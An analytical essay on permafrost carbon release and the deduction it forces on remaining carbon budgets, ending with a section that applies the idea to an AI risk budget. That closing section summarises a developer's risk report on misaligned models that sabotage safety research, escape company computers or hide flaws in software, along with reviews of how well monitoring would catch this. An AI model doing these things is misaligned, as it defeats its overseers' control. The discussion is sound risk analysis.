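Suppose a soil has 3% of its carbon in the fast pool, 20% in a slow pool that turns over in 10 years, and 77% in a passive pool that turns over in 500 years. After 50 years it would have lost all of the fast pool, nearly all of the slow pool and about a tenth of the passive pool, or 30% of its carbon. Schädel and colleagues projected losses of 20% to 90% over 50 years for their actual samples, with larger losses in soils that had more carbon relative to nitrogen.

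Fifty years of decay in a laboratory jar would take 150 to 200 years in ground that is thawed for only three or four months a year. The projection also extends well beyond the experiments, so the estimated size and turnover of the passive pool come largely from the fitted curve.

Later experiments tested whether old frozen carbon is unusually resistant to decay. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2016), in *Determinants of carbon release from the active layer and permafrost deposits*, found that permafrost from the Tibetan Plateau released at least as much CO2 per unit of carbon as the active layer above it. In the experiments compiled in *Potential carbon emissions dominated by carbon dioxide from thawed permafrost soils*, soils exposed to air released 3.4 times as much carbon as soils without oxygen. Waterlogging therefore slows carbon loss, but more of the carbon escapes as methane.

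Soil incubated in a laboratory jar has no living plants, whose roots and litter would return some carbon to it. A 13-year warming experiment on tundra included plants, and *Permafrost Thaw Accelerates Old Soil Carbon Release, Outpacing New Plant Inputs* (2025) still reports a significant loss of carbon from deep mineral soil. This is strong evidence that the loss also happens outdoors, although a single experiment cannot give a rate for the whole Arctic.

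### From stock to tonnes

The most widely used estimate, published in 2015 by a group of scientists who pool their data, the Permafrost Carbon Network, is that 5% to 15% of permafrost carbon could reach the air by 2100 if emissions stay high. This is far below the 20% to 90% from the laboratory jars because most of the frozen ground will not thaw this century, and the carbon that does thaw will have only a few decades of short summers to decay.

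The network arrived at the 5–15% range by comparing incubations, computer simulations and specialists' judgement, which gave similar amounts. No experiment produced the range directly. Because the range relies partly on simulations, it is not a fully independent test of the models.

A loss of 5% to 15% of the 1330 to 1580 PgC stored in permafrost would release 67 to 237 PgC, or about 240 to 870 GtCO2 if all of the carbon escapes as CO2. A 10% loss, the middle of the range, would release about 530 GtCO2, slightly more than the 1.5°C budget that the IPCC published in 2021.

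But that release would occur under much more warming than the budget allows. Dividing it by 3.7°C of further warming, the same rough conversion used for the AR5 range, gives 66 to 235 GtCO2 per degree, which overlaps most of AR6's permafrost range of 14 to 175. The middle value, 144, is nearly twice AR6's central estimate.

If warming stops at 1.5 or 2°C, the same amount of carbon would take well beyond this century to escape, if it escapes at all. Less ground thaws, heat takes decades to reach deep layers, and the soil refreezes every winter. Once microbes have used up the thawed carbon that decomposes quickly, the rest escapes slowly.

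### Whether the permafrost region is a source or a sink

Researchers measure CO2 exchange between land and air using flux towers, which track the gas in rising and sinking air, or closed chambers placed on the ground. Each instrument covers a small patch, so "bottom-up" studies combine these measurements with maps, satellite data and statistical or process models to estimate regional totals. "Top-down" studies, known as atmospheric inversions, start from CO2 concentrations in the air and use wind patterns to infer where the gas came from.

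*Wildfires offset the increasing but spatially heterogeneous Arctic–boreal CO2 uptake* (Virkkala, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used data from 200 sites, and its dataset of monthly measurements was at least four times larger than those in earlier studies of this kind. *Permafrost region greenhouse gas budgets suggest a weak CO2 sink* (Hugelius, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) compared the bottom-up and top-down methods. In the table, negative numbers mean that the land absorbs CO2, and a TgC is a million tonnes of carbon. Figures after ± are one standard deviation.

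| Estimate | Area | Net CO2, TgC a year | Net CO2, GtCO2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugelius and colleagues, bottom-up | Permafrost region, natural ecosystems | −29 (−709 to 455) | −0.1 (−2.6 to 1.7) |
| Hugelius and colleagues, top-down | Permafrost region, natural ecosystems | −587 (−862 to −312) | −2.2 (−3.2 to −1.1) |
| Virkkala and colleagues, without fire | Permafrost region | −249 ± 123 | −0.9 ± 0.5 |
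| Virkkala and colleagues, with fire | Permafrost region | −24 ± 123 | −0.1 ± 0.5 |
| Virkkala and colleagues, with fire | Tundra only | 64 ± 53 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |
| Virkkala and colleagues, with fire | Boreal zone only | −383 ± 101 | −1.4 ± 0.4 |

Current evidence suggests that the permafrost region is close to neutral for CO2, though it could be a moderate sink. The error ranges are probably too narrow. Virkkala and colleagues give the same ±123 with and without fire, so the range does not seem to include error in the fire estimates. Atmospheric inversions also gave a sink 1.5 to 3 times as large as theirs across the wider Arctic and boreal zone.

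The direction of the permafrost region's methane flux is clearer than its size. Hugelius and colleagues estimated a source of 38 TgC a year (22 to 53) using bottom-up methods and 15 (11 to 18) using top-down methods, and described it as stable between 2000 and 2020. They could not distinguish the combined climate effect of the region's greenhouse gases from neutral over 100 years. Over 20 years, the gases had a net warming effect because methane traps a lot of heat before it breaks down.

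The *2024 Arctic Report Card* (2024), from the US government's climate agency, describes the tundra as having shifted from a sink to a source. This is a stronger claim than Virkkala and colleagues made. They wrote only that many tundra regions "may now have started" to be sources, and noted that the change might have begun before 1990. The estimate of 64 ± 53 suggests a source, but it is little more than one standard deviation from zero.

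The trends are also mixed. Craig See and colleagues (2024), in *Decadal increases in carbon uptake offset by respiratory losses*, found that the annual CO2 sink had grown at sites without permafrost but not at sites with it. Summer uptake rose by a similar amount at both, but losses outside the growing season cancelled the gain at permafrost sites. Virkkala and colleagues used the same database and calculated that, excluding fires, annual uptake across the permafrost region grew by about 9 TgC each year. The trend was no longer significant when fires were included.

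Individual sites can be sinks or sources of CO2. Ueyama, Iwata and colleagues (2024), in *Anomalous wet summers and rising atmospheric CO2 concentrations increase the CO2 sink*, found that a spruce forest on Alaskan permafrost absorbed increasing amounts of CO2 over 20 years. Yet Virkkala and colleagues found that Alaska as a whole was neutral or a source throughout 2002–2020, and rising emissions have been linked to thaw at some Alaskan field sites. The Alaska-wide result is one of the firmer regional findings because measurements there are relatively dense.

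### Abrupt thaw in the field

Field surveys show that abrupt thaw is widespread. Caruso reports that a team at the Woodwell Climate Research Center identified more than 40,000 thaw slumps across the Arctic. To estimate emissions from that count, researchers also need to know how fast each kind of collapse spreads, how much carbon it exposes, and how long plants take to recolonise the ground.

*A Review of Abrupt Permafrost Thaw* estimates that ground collapse from abrupt thaw could affect about 20% of the permafrost region and make some 400 PgC of deep carbon vulnerable. Measurements at individual sites show that collapsed ground can be a hotspot of carbon release. The review's estimate of total carbon release by 2300, 80 ± 19 PgC (about 290 GtCO2), comes from a simple inventory model that extends such measurements to the whole region.

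Estimates of how much abrupt thaw adds to gradual thaw differ widely. In *Research priorities for the coupled Arctic land–ocean carbon cycle*, Giesse, Notz and colleagues (2026) put the addition at about 40% of the carbon lost, with high uncertainty. In the 2026 simulations by Schädel and colleagues, abrupt thaw reduced the carbon budget almost as much as gradual thaw did. Both figures can be right, because the reduction in the budget also depends on how much of the carbon escapes as methane.

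Even gradual thaw is easy to underestimate. Field teams usually push a rod into the ground until it hits ice, which gives the depth of the thawed layer below the surface. If melting ice has made the surface sink, this measurement misses part of the thaw. Northern Arizona University reports that when a team corrected for the sinking at an experimental site, its estimate of newly thawed carbon rose by 37% to 113%.

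Dry ground can also release methane. Walter Anthony, Anthony and colleagues, in *Upland Yedoma taliks are an unpredicted source of atmospheric methane*, studied taliks, pockets of soil that stay unfrozen all year. These uplands emitted methane, although scientists had expected drying soils to consume more of it. Most of the emissions came in winter, when the frozen surface stopped microbes from consuming the gas on its way up.

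### The 2026 finding on deep carbon

A June 2026 modelling study drew attention to carbon more than three metres underground, but it did not measure carbon escaping from that depth. Xi, Ciais and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Net release of CO2 from thawing permafrost soil carbon*. They used the land model ORCHIDEE-MICT to simulate how yedoma and northern peat built up over thousands of years, and then projected the effect of warming to 2100.

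With the deep carbon included, northern land absorbed 47 to 74 PgC (about 170 to 270 GtCO2) less between 1900 and 2100 than in the earlier version of the model, depending on the scenario. Under high emissions, northern soils changed from a net sink to a net source of up to 32 PgC. Much of the change came from yedoma, as the active layer deepened rapidly after mid-century.

*How a new permafrost climate model fits a dangerous pattern* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) puts the switch to a carbon source around 2055 and concludes that existing budgets for 2°C are too large. They may be, but the study alone does not show by how much. It counts from 1900, whereas a remaining budget starts now, and the switch appears under high emissions, which a 2°C budget rules out. AR6 already deducts something for permafrost, so only deep carbon missing from that estimate would add to the deduction.

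Rock-Torcivia also calls the projection a conservative lower bound, because the model leaves out abrupt thaw, methane and interactions between fire and permafrost. Those omissions probably do make the estimate too low, but the model also leaves out vegetation changes and nutrient feedbacks, whose omission could make it too high. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues note in *The Fate of Deep Permafrost Carbon in Northern High Latitudes* that extra CO2 and available soil nitrogen help plants grow and absorb carbon.

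Observations give the finding some support. Xi and colleagues report that adding the deep deposits brought the model closer to carbon-cycle observations. In the model, as in field data, colder soils kept more carbon that decomposes easily. Many of the models the IPCC uses are built on the opposite assumption.

### Why the records cannot isolate the feedback

The 200 sites in Virkkala and colleagues' database provide 4897 months of data, an average of about two years each. Only nine sites had more than seven years of year-round measurements, and only one of those, a Finnish forest, showed a statistically significant trend, which was towards greater uptake. *Impact of Long‐Term Drainage on Carbon Fluxes in the High‐Latitude Permafrost Region* reports eight years of continuous data from two towers, which also showed no clear trend in the carbon balance because it varied so much from year to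 year.

Siberia has more than half of the region's permafrost carbon and some of the sparsest data. Winter measurements are sparse everywhere, even though soils lose much of the carbon they gained in summer during those months. A 2019 estimate, quoted in *Over a third of the Arctic boreal region now releases more carbon*, put the winter loss at 1662 TgC a year. Virkkala and colleagues found lower losses for October to April. A 10% error in the 2019 figure would be about seven times the size of the net balance of −24 TgC that Virkkala and colleagues calculated for the whole year.

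Their regional map also does not fully capture the feedback. They had no detailed maps of permafrost thaw for the statistical model, and they described the model's coverage of fire and ground collapse as incomplete. The model can reflect thaw only indirectly, through temperature, vegetation and its other variables.

Even a perfect record of net exchange would not be enough to calculate the deduction. Wetlands emitted methane long before people warmed the climate, and only the increase caused by warming counts as a feedback. For CO2, a flux tower measures the loss from thawed soil and the gain from faster-growing plants together. TCRE already includes the gain, so subtracting only the net loss from the budget would count the gain twice.

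That plant response can be large. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists Discover 2°C Warming Boosts Arctic Carbon Sink but Weakens Alpine One* (2025) describes research in which warming strengthened the Arctic sink. A region can therefore remain carbon neutral, or absorb more carbon, while emissions from its permafrost are already reducing the budget.

### How far the data narrow the modelled range

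Flux data rule out a present net release from the permafrost region on the scale of fossil fuel emissions. Two standard deviations above Virkkala and colleagues' central value is about 220 TgC a year, or 0.8 GtCO2, which is 2% of human emissions. A separate inventory based on more than 1000 flux measurements has a much wider range, with an upper end of 661 TgC a year, or 2.4 GtCO2.

These measurements are much less useful for testing AR6's estimate that permafrost releases 18 PgC as CO2 per degree of warming, with a range of 3 to 41. The world warmed by roughly 0.02°C a year during the measurement period, so if the release kept pace with warming, permafrost would have been losing about 360 TgC a year, with a range of 60 to 820. The low end is smaller than the measurement error. To offset the central value, ecosystems would have had to retain extra carbon equal to about 5% of the region's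 yearly photosynthesis, or 12% to offset the high end. Ecosystems return most of the carbon they absorb, so the high end is difficult to reconcile with a neutral carbon balance. However, delays between thaw and decay would make the present loss smaller and weaken the test.

Thawed permafrost carbon decays both in the laboratory and in the field, so the gross release cannot be zero. The laboratory results do not set a useful upper limit. Even 41 PgC per degree is only about 3% of the stock, so the ground contains more than enough carbon for any of the modelled losses this century. For abrupt thaw and carbon below three metres, measurements show that the carbon exists and that some of it is vulnerable, but they do not yet give a release per degree that could replace the model estimates.

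## How uncertainty in the deduction affects budgets in use

People who use carbon budgets still work with the IPCC's estimate of the missing feedbacks, 26 ± 97 GtCO2 per degree of further warming, because neither simulations nor measurements have narrowed it. The standard deviation is almost four times the central value. How to handle this uncertainty depends on whether the user wants an unbiased estimate of the budget or protection against exceeding it.

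### The arithmetic of 26 ± 97

Zero is 0.27 standard deviations below the deduction's central value (26 ÷ 97), so if the distribution is normal, there is about a 39% chance that the missing feedbacks enlarge the budget.

The deduction in GtCO2 is the rate multiplied by the warming still to come. The table lists the deduction for a given chance that it is large enough. The AR6 rows start from the 2010–2019 average temperature. The last row starts from the 2016–2025 average of 1.24°C, which the newest budgets use.

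| Budget | Warming left | 50% (central value) | 84% (one standard deviation more) | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR6, 1.5°C | 0.43°C | 11 | 53 | 80 |
| AR6, 2°C | 0.93°C | 24 | 114 | 173 |
| 2026 update, 1.5°C | 0.26°C | 7 | 32 | 48 |

From AR6's starting point, SR1.5's flat deduction of 100 GtCO2 had about a 98% chance of being large enough to cover the unrepresented feedbacks at 1.5°C and an 80% chance at 2°C.

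The last row also shows a flaw in the method. Since AR6, the standard deviation at 1.5°C has fallen from 42 to 25 GtCO2 because less warming remains before the limit, even though understanding of the feedbacks has improved little. But carbon in ground that has already thawed does not become more predictable as the world approaches 1.5°C.

By this arithmetic, a loss of 100 GtCO2 at 1.5°C is now 3.7 standard deviations from the centre, which makes it nearly impossible. But the ± 97 excludes abrupt thaw and northern fire, which together account for a loss of 87 GtCO2 in the 2026 simulations by Schädel and colleagues.

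### Best estimate or safety margin

Subtracting a best estimate corrects a bias. If the true value is as likely to be above 26 GtCO2 per degree as below it, a budget reduced by that amount will be too large about as often as it is too small. A safety margin is a further deduction that makes exceeding the true budget less likely. Of the 53 GtCO2 in the table, 11 is the correction and 42 is the margin.

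With a deduction of 53 GtCO2, there is an 84% chance that the feedbacks will reduce the budget by less than that, in which case people will have given up emissions that the temperature limit allowed. Whether this deduction is worth making depends on how much worse it is to exceed the limit than to cut emissions faster than necessary, which cannot be determined from climate models.

Anyone who picks a budget with a high probability of success has already bought a margin. In AR6, moving from a 50% to an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C removes 200 GtCO2, about eighteen times the feedback deduction. Taking off another 42 GtCO2 for the feedbacks would probably be too much, because TCRE and the feedbacks are unlikely to both turn out badly. If their errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

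√(200² + 42²) ≈ 204

On that assumption, an extra 4 GtCO2 is enough to keep the chance at 83%. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the full 42 GtCO2 would be needed. The right allowance for the known spread is between these two values, and probably near 4 GtCO2 unless strong feedbacks and a high TCRE tend to occur together.

The case is stronger for a separate margin to cover processes that the IPCC did not include. The 87 GtCO2 for abrupt thaw and fire gives one indication of how large that margin might need to be, although it is a central estimate.

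### Whether the published probabilities include the ± 97

The labels in AR6 leave it unclear whether the budget probabilities include the uncertainty in the deduction. According to a note to the budget table in the summary for policymakers, the probabilities reflect uncertainty in TCRE and in additional Earth system feedbacks, which implies that they include the ± 97. In the underlying chapter, Canadell and colleagues label the same columns as percentiles of TCRE.

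Including the spread in the deduction would lower the 83% budget by about 4 GtCO2 at 1.5°C and 9 GtCO2 at 2°C. The IPCC rounds its budgets to the nearest 50 GtCO2, so readers cannot tell from the published budgets whether the probabilities include that spread. For practical purposes, AR6's probabilities reflect uncertainty in TCRE alone.

The probabilities in the *Indicators of Global Climate Change*, a yearly update of AR6's main figures in Earth System Science Data, cover only uncertainty in TCRE. Including uncertainty in the feedback deduction would lower its 83% budget for 1.5°C from 30 to about 27 GtCO2, which still rounds to 30.

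Uncertainty in the zero emissions commitment (ZEC) and non-CO2 warming affects the budgets far more than uncertainty in the missing feedbacks. When all three are included, the budgets for low temperature limits become negative for high probabilities of staying within the limit. A negative budget means that people would have to remove more CO2 than they emit to bring warming back to the limit. Most of the shortfall comes from uncertainty in ZEC.

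### The deduction in a full probability distribution

Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets*, used a simulation to combine uncertainty in the deduction with other uncertainties. For each temperature limit, they drew 10 million random values of TCRE, ZEC and the feedback rate. They multiplied the feedback rate by the warming still to come, put each set of values into the budget equation with a best estimate of non-CO2 warming, and calculated the percentiles of the resulting budgets. They treated the three quantities as independent, although they thought these were probably related.

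The study's recommended budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was 250 GtCO2 from the start of 2023. The 17th to 83rd percentile range was −170 to 840 GtCO2. Including uncertainty in the climate's response to non-CO2 emissions changed this range only slightly, to between −200 and 830. For 2°C, the central budget was 1220 GtCO2, with a full range of 600 to 2240.

The feedbacks contribute very little to these ranges. Their variance is about 1% of the variance from ZEC at 1.5°C and about 5% at 2°C. Lamboll and colleagues did not test other values for the feedback rate, on the grounds that its effect is small for limits below 2.5°C.

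Not testing the deduction is reasonable if 26 ± 97 is about right, but this assumes the estimate that needs testing. If the missing feedbacks reduced the budget by 124 GtCO2 at 1.5°C, as in the 2026 simulations with gradual thaw, abrupt thaw and fire, a 250 GtCO2 budget would shrink by almost half.

Lamboll and colleagues tested many other choices. The table shows how some of them change the 1.5°C budget, in GtCO2, for different chances of staying within the limit. Before these changes, the budget for a 50% chance was about 320 GtCO2.

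| Change to the calculation | 50% chance | 66% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count warming after net zero but ignore any cooling | −123 | −43 | 0 |
| Assume no uncertainty in ZEC | +4 | +102 | +327 |
| Measure non-CO2 warming when temperature peaks instead of at net zero | −50 | −48 | −48 |
| Use a lognormal distribution for TCRE | +22 | +10 | +10 |
| Switch on permafrost in one emulator | −3 | −3 | −3 |

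The last row reflects only part of permafrost's effect. Switching on the emulator's permafrost module changes only the estimate of non-CO2 warming, because the feedback deduction already includes permafrost's effect on the warming from CO2.

Changes to the emulators had a larger effect than most of these choices. A new version of MAGICC, the emulator behind AR6's budgets, reduced the 1.5°C budget by more than 100 GtCO2 because its developers had calibrated it to revised estimates of past aerosol pollution. That reduction is as large as SR1.5's feedback deduction and about ten times as large as AR6's.

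Human choices affect the budget even more. Lamboll and colleagues calculated the budget separately for different economic models and storylines about population, technology and farming. The results ranged from 80 to 490 GtCO2, depending on how far each scenario cut methane and other non-CO2 emissions.

Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *An integrated approach to quantifying uncertainties in the remaining carbon budget*, took another route and did without a feedback deduction. They estimated TCRE from observations:

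TCRE = human-caused warming × (1 − non-CO2 share of the heating effect) ÷ total CO2 emitted

Their central values of 1.18°C, 14% and 2350 GtCO2 give about 0.43°C per 1000 GtCO2, close to their published median of 0.44. Observed warming already includes whatever permafrost and wetlands have contributed so far, so a separate deduction would count that contribution twice.

Observations cannot include carbon that has not yet escaped, so Matthews and colleagues allowed for slow releases by raising the central value of ZEC to zero. The models they used simulated slight cooling after net zero, averaging 0.03 to 0.06°C, but most lacked permafrost carbon. They based the size of the increase on how much permafrost changed ZEC in one model they could compare with and without it.

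In their budget equation, that adjustment amounts to roughly 55 to 110 GtCO2, or five to ten times AR6's deduction at 1.5°C. A method with no feedback term can therefore include a larger allowance for permafrost than a method with one.

One study estimated a median budget for 1.5°C of 440 GtCO2 from 2020, a budget of 230 GtCO2 for a 67% chance, and a 17% chance that the budget was already below zero. The 67% budget rose from 230 to 300 GtCO2 when uncertainty in the zero emissions commitment (ZEC) alone was removed, to 290 for past warming alone, and to 260 for the present non-CO2 share alone. Different choices about future non-CO2 emissions moved the median by 170 GtCO2 in either direction.

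The method assumes that feedbacks will not speed up enough in the next few decades to make the observed TCRE a poor guide. Matthews and colleagues consider the method best suited to limits below 2°C and to this century. Permafrost could undermine that assumption sooner than most feedbacks because of the delay between thaw and decay.

### Budgets in use in 2026

The latest *Indicators of Global Climate Change* applies AR6's deduction at the same rate. For an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, the calculation starts with 1.24°C of average human-caused warming over 2016–2025 and allows 0.10°C for future non-CO2 warming. This leaves 0.16°C, which at 0.45°C per 1000 GtCO2 equals about 360 GtCO2. Subtracting the 213 GtCO2 that people emitted from the middle of that decade to the end of 2025, and 7 GtCO2 for missing feedbacks, leads to the published budget of 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2026.

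The deduction is 7 GtCO2, or about two months of human emissions at the current rate. It would be 3 GtCO2 if the calculation started from warming in 2025 alone instead of the ten-year average.

The 1.5°C budget is 370 GtCO2 smaller than the one in AR6. About 250 GtCO2 of the reduction comes from emissions between 2020 and 2025, about 100 from the revised treatment of aerosols, a few tens from higher estimates of recent warming, and about 10 from a newer set of scenarios. The feedback deduction had almost no effect on the change, because it shrank by only about 4 GtCO2.

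The Global Carbon Project, an international group that tracks emissions and carbon sinks, gave larger budgets from the same date in its 2025 assessment: 170 GtCO2 for 1.5°C, 525 for 1.7°C and 1055 for 2°C. The figures for 1.5°C and 2°C match an average of AR6's budgets and those in the previous edition of the *Indicators*, after subtracting later emissions from both. If the project calculated them that way, they also include a deduction at AR6's rate, because both sets of budgets include one.

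The two budgets for 1.5°C differ by 40 GtCO2, which is almost six times the feedback deduction in the smaller budget. The next table shows what share of each budget a flat 100 GtCO2 deduction would now remove.

| Budget from January 2026 | Size, GtCO2 | Share taken by 100 GtCO2 |
|---|---|---|
| *Indicators*, 1.5°C | 130 | 77% |
| Global Carbon Project, 1.5°C | 170 | 59% |
| Global Carbon Project, 1.7°C | 525 | 19% |
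| Global Carbon Project, 2°C | 1055 | 9% |

These shares slightly overstate the effect, because the published budgets already include a small deduction. Replacing the 7 GtCO2 deduction in the *Indicators* budget with 100 GtCO2 would leave 37 GtCO2. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 GtCO2 for 2026, so the remaining budget would run out within that year.

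However, the flat 100 GtCO2 correction is now out of date, because SR1.5 counted it from 2018 and the feedbacks have released some of their carbon since then. The 87 GtCO2 estimate for abrupt thaw and fire is better to test with because it counts from 2025. Subtracting it from the 130 GtCO2 budget would leave 43 GtCO2, or about one year of emissions.

At 1.5°C, the choice of deduction can determine whether any budget remains. Current pathways exceed 1.5°C before returning to it, so for policy, whether a budget remains matters less than how much CO2 people will have to remove afterwards. At 2°C, the choice of deduction affects roughly a tenth to a fifth of the budget.

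### Counting the same carbon twice

As modelling groups add permafrost to their standard Earth system models, TCRE in those models should rise and the budgets calculated from it should fall. Keeping the old deduction would then subtract the permafrost carbon a second time.

AR6's central estimate for permafrost CO2 emissions is 66 GtCO2 per degree of warming. If every model included a feedback of that size, TCRE would rise by about 3%. The uncertainty in TCRE is about 40% in either direction, so the change would be too small to notice from the new value alone.

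The net deduction should then change sign. Removing 66 from the IPCC's net figure of 26 GtCO2 per °C leaves −40, because the remaining feedbacks cool the planet on balance. For the 0.26°C left before 1.5°C, the correct adjustment would be to add about 10 GtCO2 instead of subtracting 7. Keeping the current deduction would therefore make the budget 17 GtCO2 too small, an error equal to 13% of the current budget. For 2°C, the error would be about 50 GtCO2.

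Some models will include permafrost feedbacks before others. If half of the models behind a TCRE estimate included them, assessors should remove roughly half of the permafrost part of the deduction. This fraction is only approximate because the models' permafrost feedbacks may be stronger or weaker than AR6's estimate. Assessors would also need a list of the processes in each model.

Permafrost emissions can also enter a budget through other terms. TCRE estimates based on observations include past releases. ZEC can include later releases, as in Matthews and colleagues, and an emulator with a permafrost module can count some releases in non-CO2 warming. Lamboll and colleagues describe a related problem with forests and farmland, where researchers do not always separate human land-use emissions from natural feedbacks in the same way. They propose using one definition in every term.

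The budget cut in *Leveraging Multi-Model Land-Use Emissions Reveals a Rising Airborne Fraction of Atmospheric CO2* shows how large an overlap can be. J. Eduardo Vera-Valdés of Aalborg University compares the share of emitted CO2 that stayed in the air in 2024, which he puts at 0.48 to 0.50, with the usual 0.44:

Cut = budget × (1 − 0.44 ÷ new share)

This takes 23 to 48 GtCO2 (8% to 12%) off a budget of 300 to 400 GtCO2. Vera-Valdés acknowledges in the supplement that the rise AR6's models already project reduces the additional cut. If the models capture the full rise, no further deduction is needed.

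He also applies the 2024 share to all future emissions, whereas the true effect depends on how the share changes until net zero. For both reasons, he calls the result an order-of-magnitude illustration. But the abstract gives the 23 to 48 GtCO2 without these caveats. A reader who subtracted it from an AR6 budget could remove two to four times AR6's feedback deduction for an effect that the models already include.

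### What happened when users subtracted the 100

Readers of SR1.5 had to subtract the 100 GtCO2 themselves. Planès, Delbecq and colleagues (2021) did so in *Simulation and evaluation of sustainable climate trajectories for aviation*, for a tool that compares future emissions from air travel with the world's carbon budget. They took SR1.5's budgets for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C (580 GtCO2) and 2°C (1500 GtCO2), then subtracted 100 GtCO2 and the emissions from 2018 and 2019 from each.

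Planès and colleagues assumed that world emissions would fall by a constant percentage each year until 2100, and calculated how much of the budget people would use by 2050. Because the budget ran to 2100, subtracting 100 GtCO2 for unrepresented feedbacks followed SR1.5's advice for targets at that date. But they treated the deduction as exact and did not test other values.

Repeating their calculation without the deduction shows what it changed:

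| Result | 1.5°C with deduction | 1.5°C without | 2°C with deduction | 2°C without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World budget to 2050, GtCO2 | 378 | about 460 | 865 | about 900 |
| Yearly cut in world emissions | 9.9% | 8.1% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Share used by the aviation industry's 2020 plan | 6.5% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

At 1.5°C, the deduction raises the required yearly emissions cut by almost two percentage points. At 2°C, it has little effect by 2050, because the larger budget lasts longer and most of the deducted 100 GtCO2 would have been emitted in the second half of the century.

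The deduction does not change the study's conclusion about aviation. Aviation produced 2.6% of world CO2 emissions in 2019, and the industry's plan would emit 24.7 GtCO2 by 2050. With or without the deduction, the plan would use more than 2.6% of the budget for either temperature limit, though only slightly more at 2°C without the deduction.

Another assumption in the same tool could have outweighed the 100 GtCO2 deduction. Planès and colleagues included an option to enlarge the budget by the amount of CO2 that people might capture with bioenergy and store underground. This amount ranged from zero to 1191 GtCO2 by 2100 in the IPCC pathways they considered, and they set it to zero for their main results.

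Other users worked with the headline budgets, which don't include the deduction. News coverage in 2018 put these budgets at 10 and 14 years of emissions. With the deduction, they would have been roughly 8 and 11 years.

Leaving out the deduction can also reverse a comparison between studies. Matthews and colleagues described their median budget of 440 GtCO2 as 60 GtCO2 smaller than SR1.5's, after adjusting both to start in 2020. But their budget, unlike SR1.5's headline figure, allows for the missing feedbacks. Subtracting the 100 GtCO2 deduction from SR1.5's budget lowers it to 400 GtCO2, which makes theirs 40 GtCO2 larger. For a 67% chance, the gap shrinks from 110 to 10 GtCO2.

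Since AR6, the IPCC's budgets have already included the deduction, so users no longer have to decide whether to make it. Anyone who still follows the 2018 instruction and subtracts 100 GtCO2 from one of these newer budgets will count feedbacks twice unless they first add back the IPCC's deduction.

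## Whether the deduction can guide a reserve in an AI risk budget

An AI risk budget would be the maximum total probability of catastrophe from AI that society tolerates. A regulator would divide it among the sources of risk, much as governments divide a carbon budget among countries and industries.

A reserve is the part of an AI risk budget that the regulator keeps for hazards the risk assessment has missed. The case for one is that every assessment leaves something out. If the known hazards use up the entire budget, a single overlooked hazard takes the true total above the ceiling. Climate scientists have a similar problem with the feedbacks that their models lack.

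### Proposals so far

CFG, a European think tank, wants governments to set strict risk thresholds for advanced AI, as they do for other high-risk technologies. It warns against waiting for disasters before acting, as the United States did with federal dams, which had no safety guidelines until after several major failures in the 1970s.

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes a cap on the computing power that developers use for high-stakes training runs. Developers would buy and trade permits, and independent evaluations would determine how many each one needs. A developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing. The cap would limit computing power weighted by risk, but would not set a maximum probability of harm.

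*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, a page from the Delegation Risk Framework project, comes closest to an AI risk budget. It starts from the remaining carbon budget and describes how a similar total for AI could pass down from society to sectors, organisations and single systems. It includes a safety margin as a step in setting the cap, but gives no size for the margin or method for choosing one. A companion page, *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, lists margins against "model uncertainty and unknown unknowns" among five essentials of any such scheme. Its examples include pharmacology, which uses uncertainty factors of 100 to 1000.

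None of these proposals bases its margin on the feedback deduction, so the arguments below for and against applying it to AI are new analysis rather than published positions.

### How the parts correspond

| Carbon budget | AI risk budget |
|---|---|
| Temperature limit and the chance of staying within it | Highest tolerated probability of catastrophe over a stated period |
| CO2 emissions | Activity, such as computing power or hours of work by AI agents |
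| TCRE | Risk per unit of activity |
| Non-CO2 warming | Risk from AI outside the scheme |
| Zero emissions commitment | Risk that continues after the activity stops |
| Missing feedbacks | Hazards absent from the assessment |
| Feedback deduction | Reserve |

The budget equation then becomes:

Permitted activity = (ceiling − risk from outside the scheme − reserve) ÷ risk per unit of activity

Unlike the feedback deduction, the reserve is inside the bracket, because an overlooked AI hazard uses up probability directly.

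The two budgets are also used up differently. Each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted leaves less of the carbon budget for later years. If developers run a 0.1% risk of catastrophe this year and nothing happens, that risk usually doesn't carry over into the next year, though it can, for instance if a model has hidden a flaw in software that people go on using. Even so, a 0.1% allowance renewed every year for a century adds up to a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. A ceiling on the total risk over a long period is closer to a carbon budget than an annual allowance is.

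### What a current AI risk assessment can miss

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publishes regular assessments of the catastrophic risks they pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a long section on misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts in ways its developers would object to. It lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping from the company's computers. For each type of misalignment, the risk is a product of three factors:

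Risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

For pathways outside its list of eight, Anthropic relies on a claim headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". The assessment therefore addresses omitted hazards only by arguing that little is missing. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but argues that dealing with those eight pathways does not deal with the other hazards. In Mowshowitz's view, the eight would be good evidence about the rest only if they were a "held out test set", meaning hazards that Anthropic had not specifically prepared for. Mowshowitz also finds it odd that the core threat models exclude cyberattacks.

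METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

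The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Their doubts are about the method and are not evidence that the risk is higher than Anthropic thinks.

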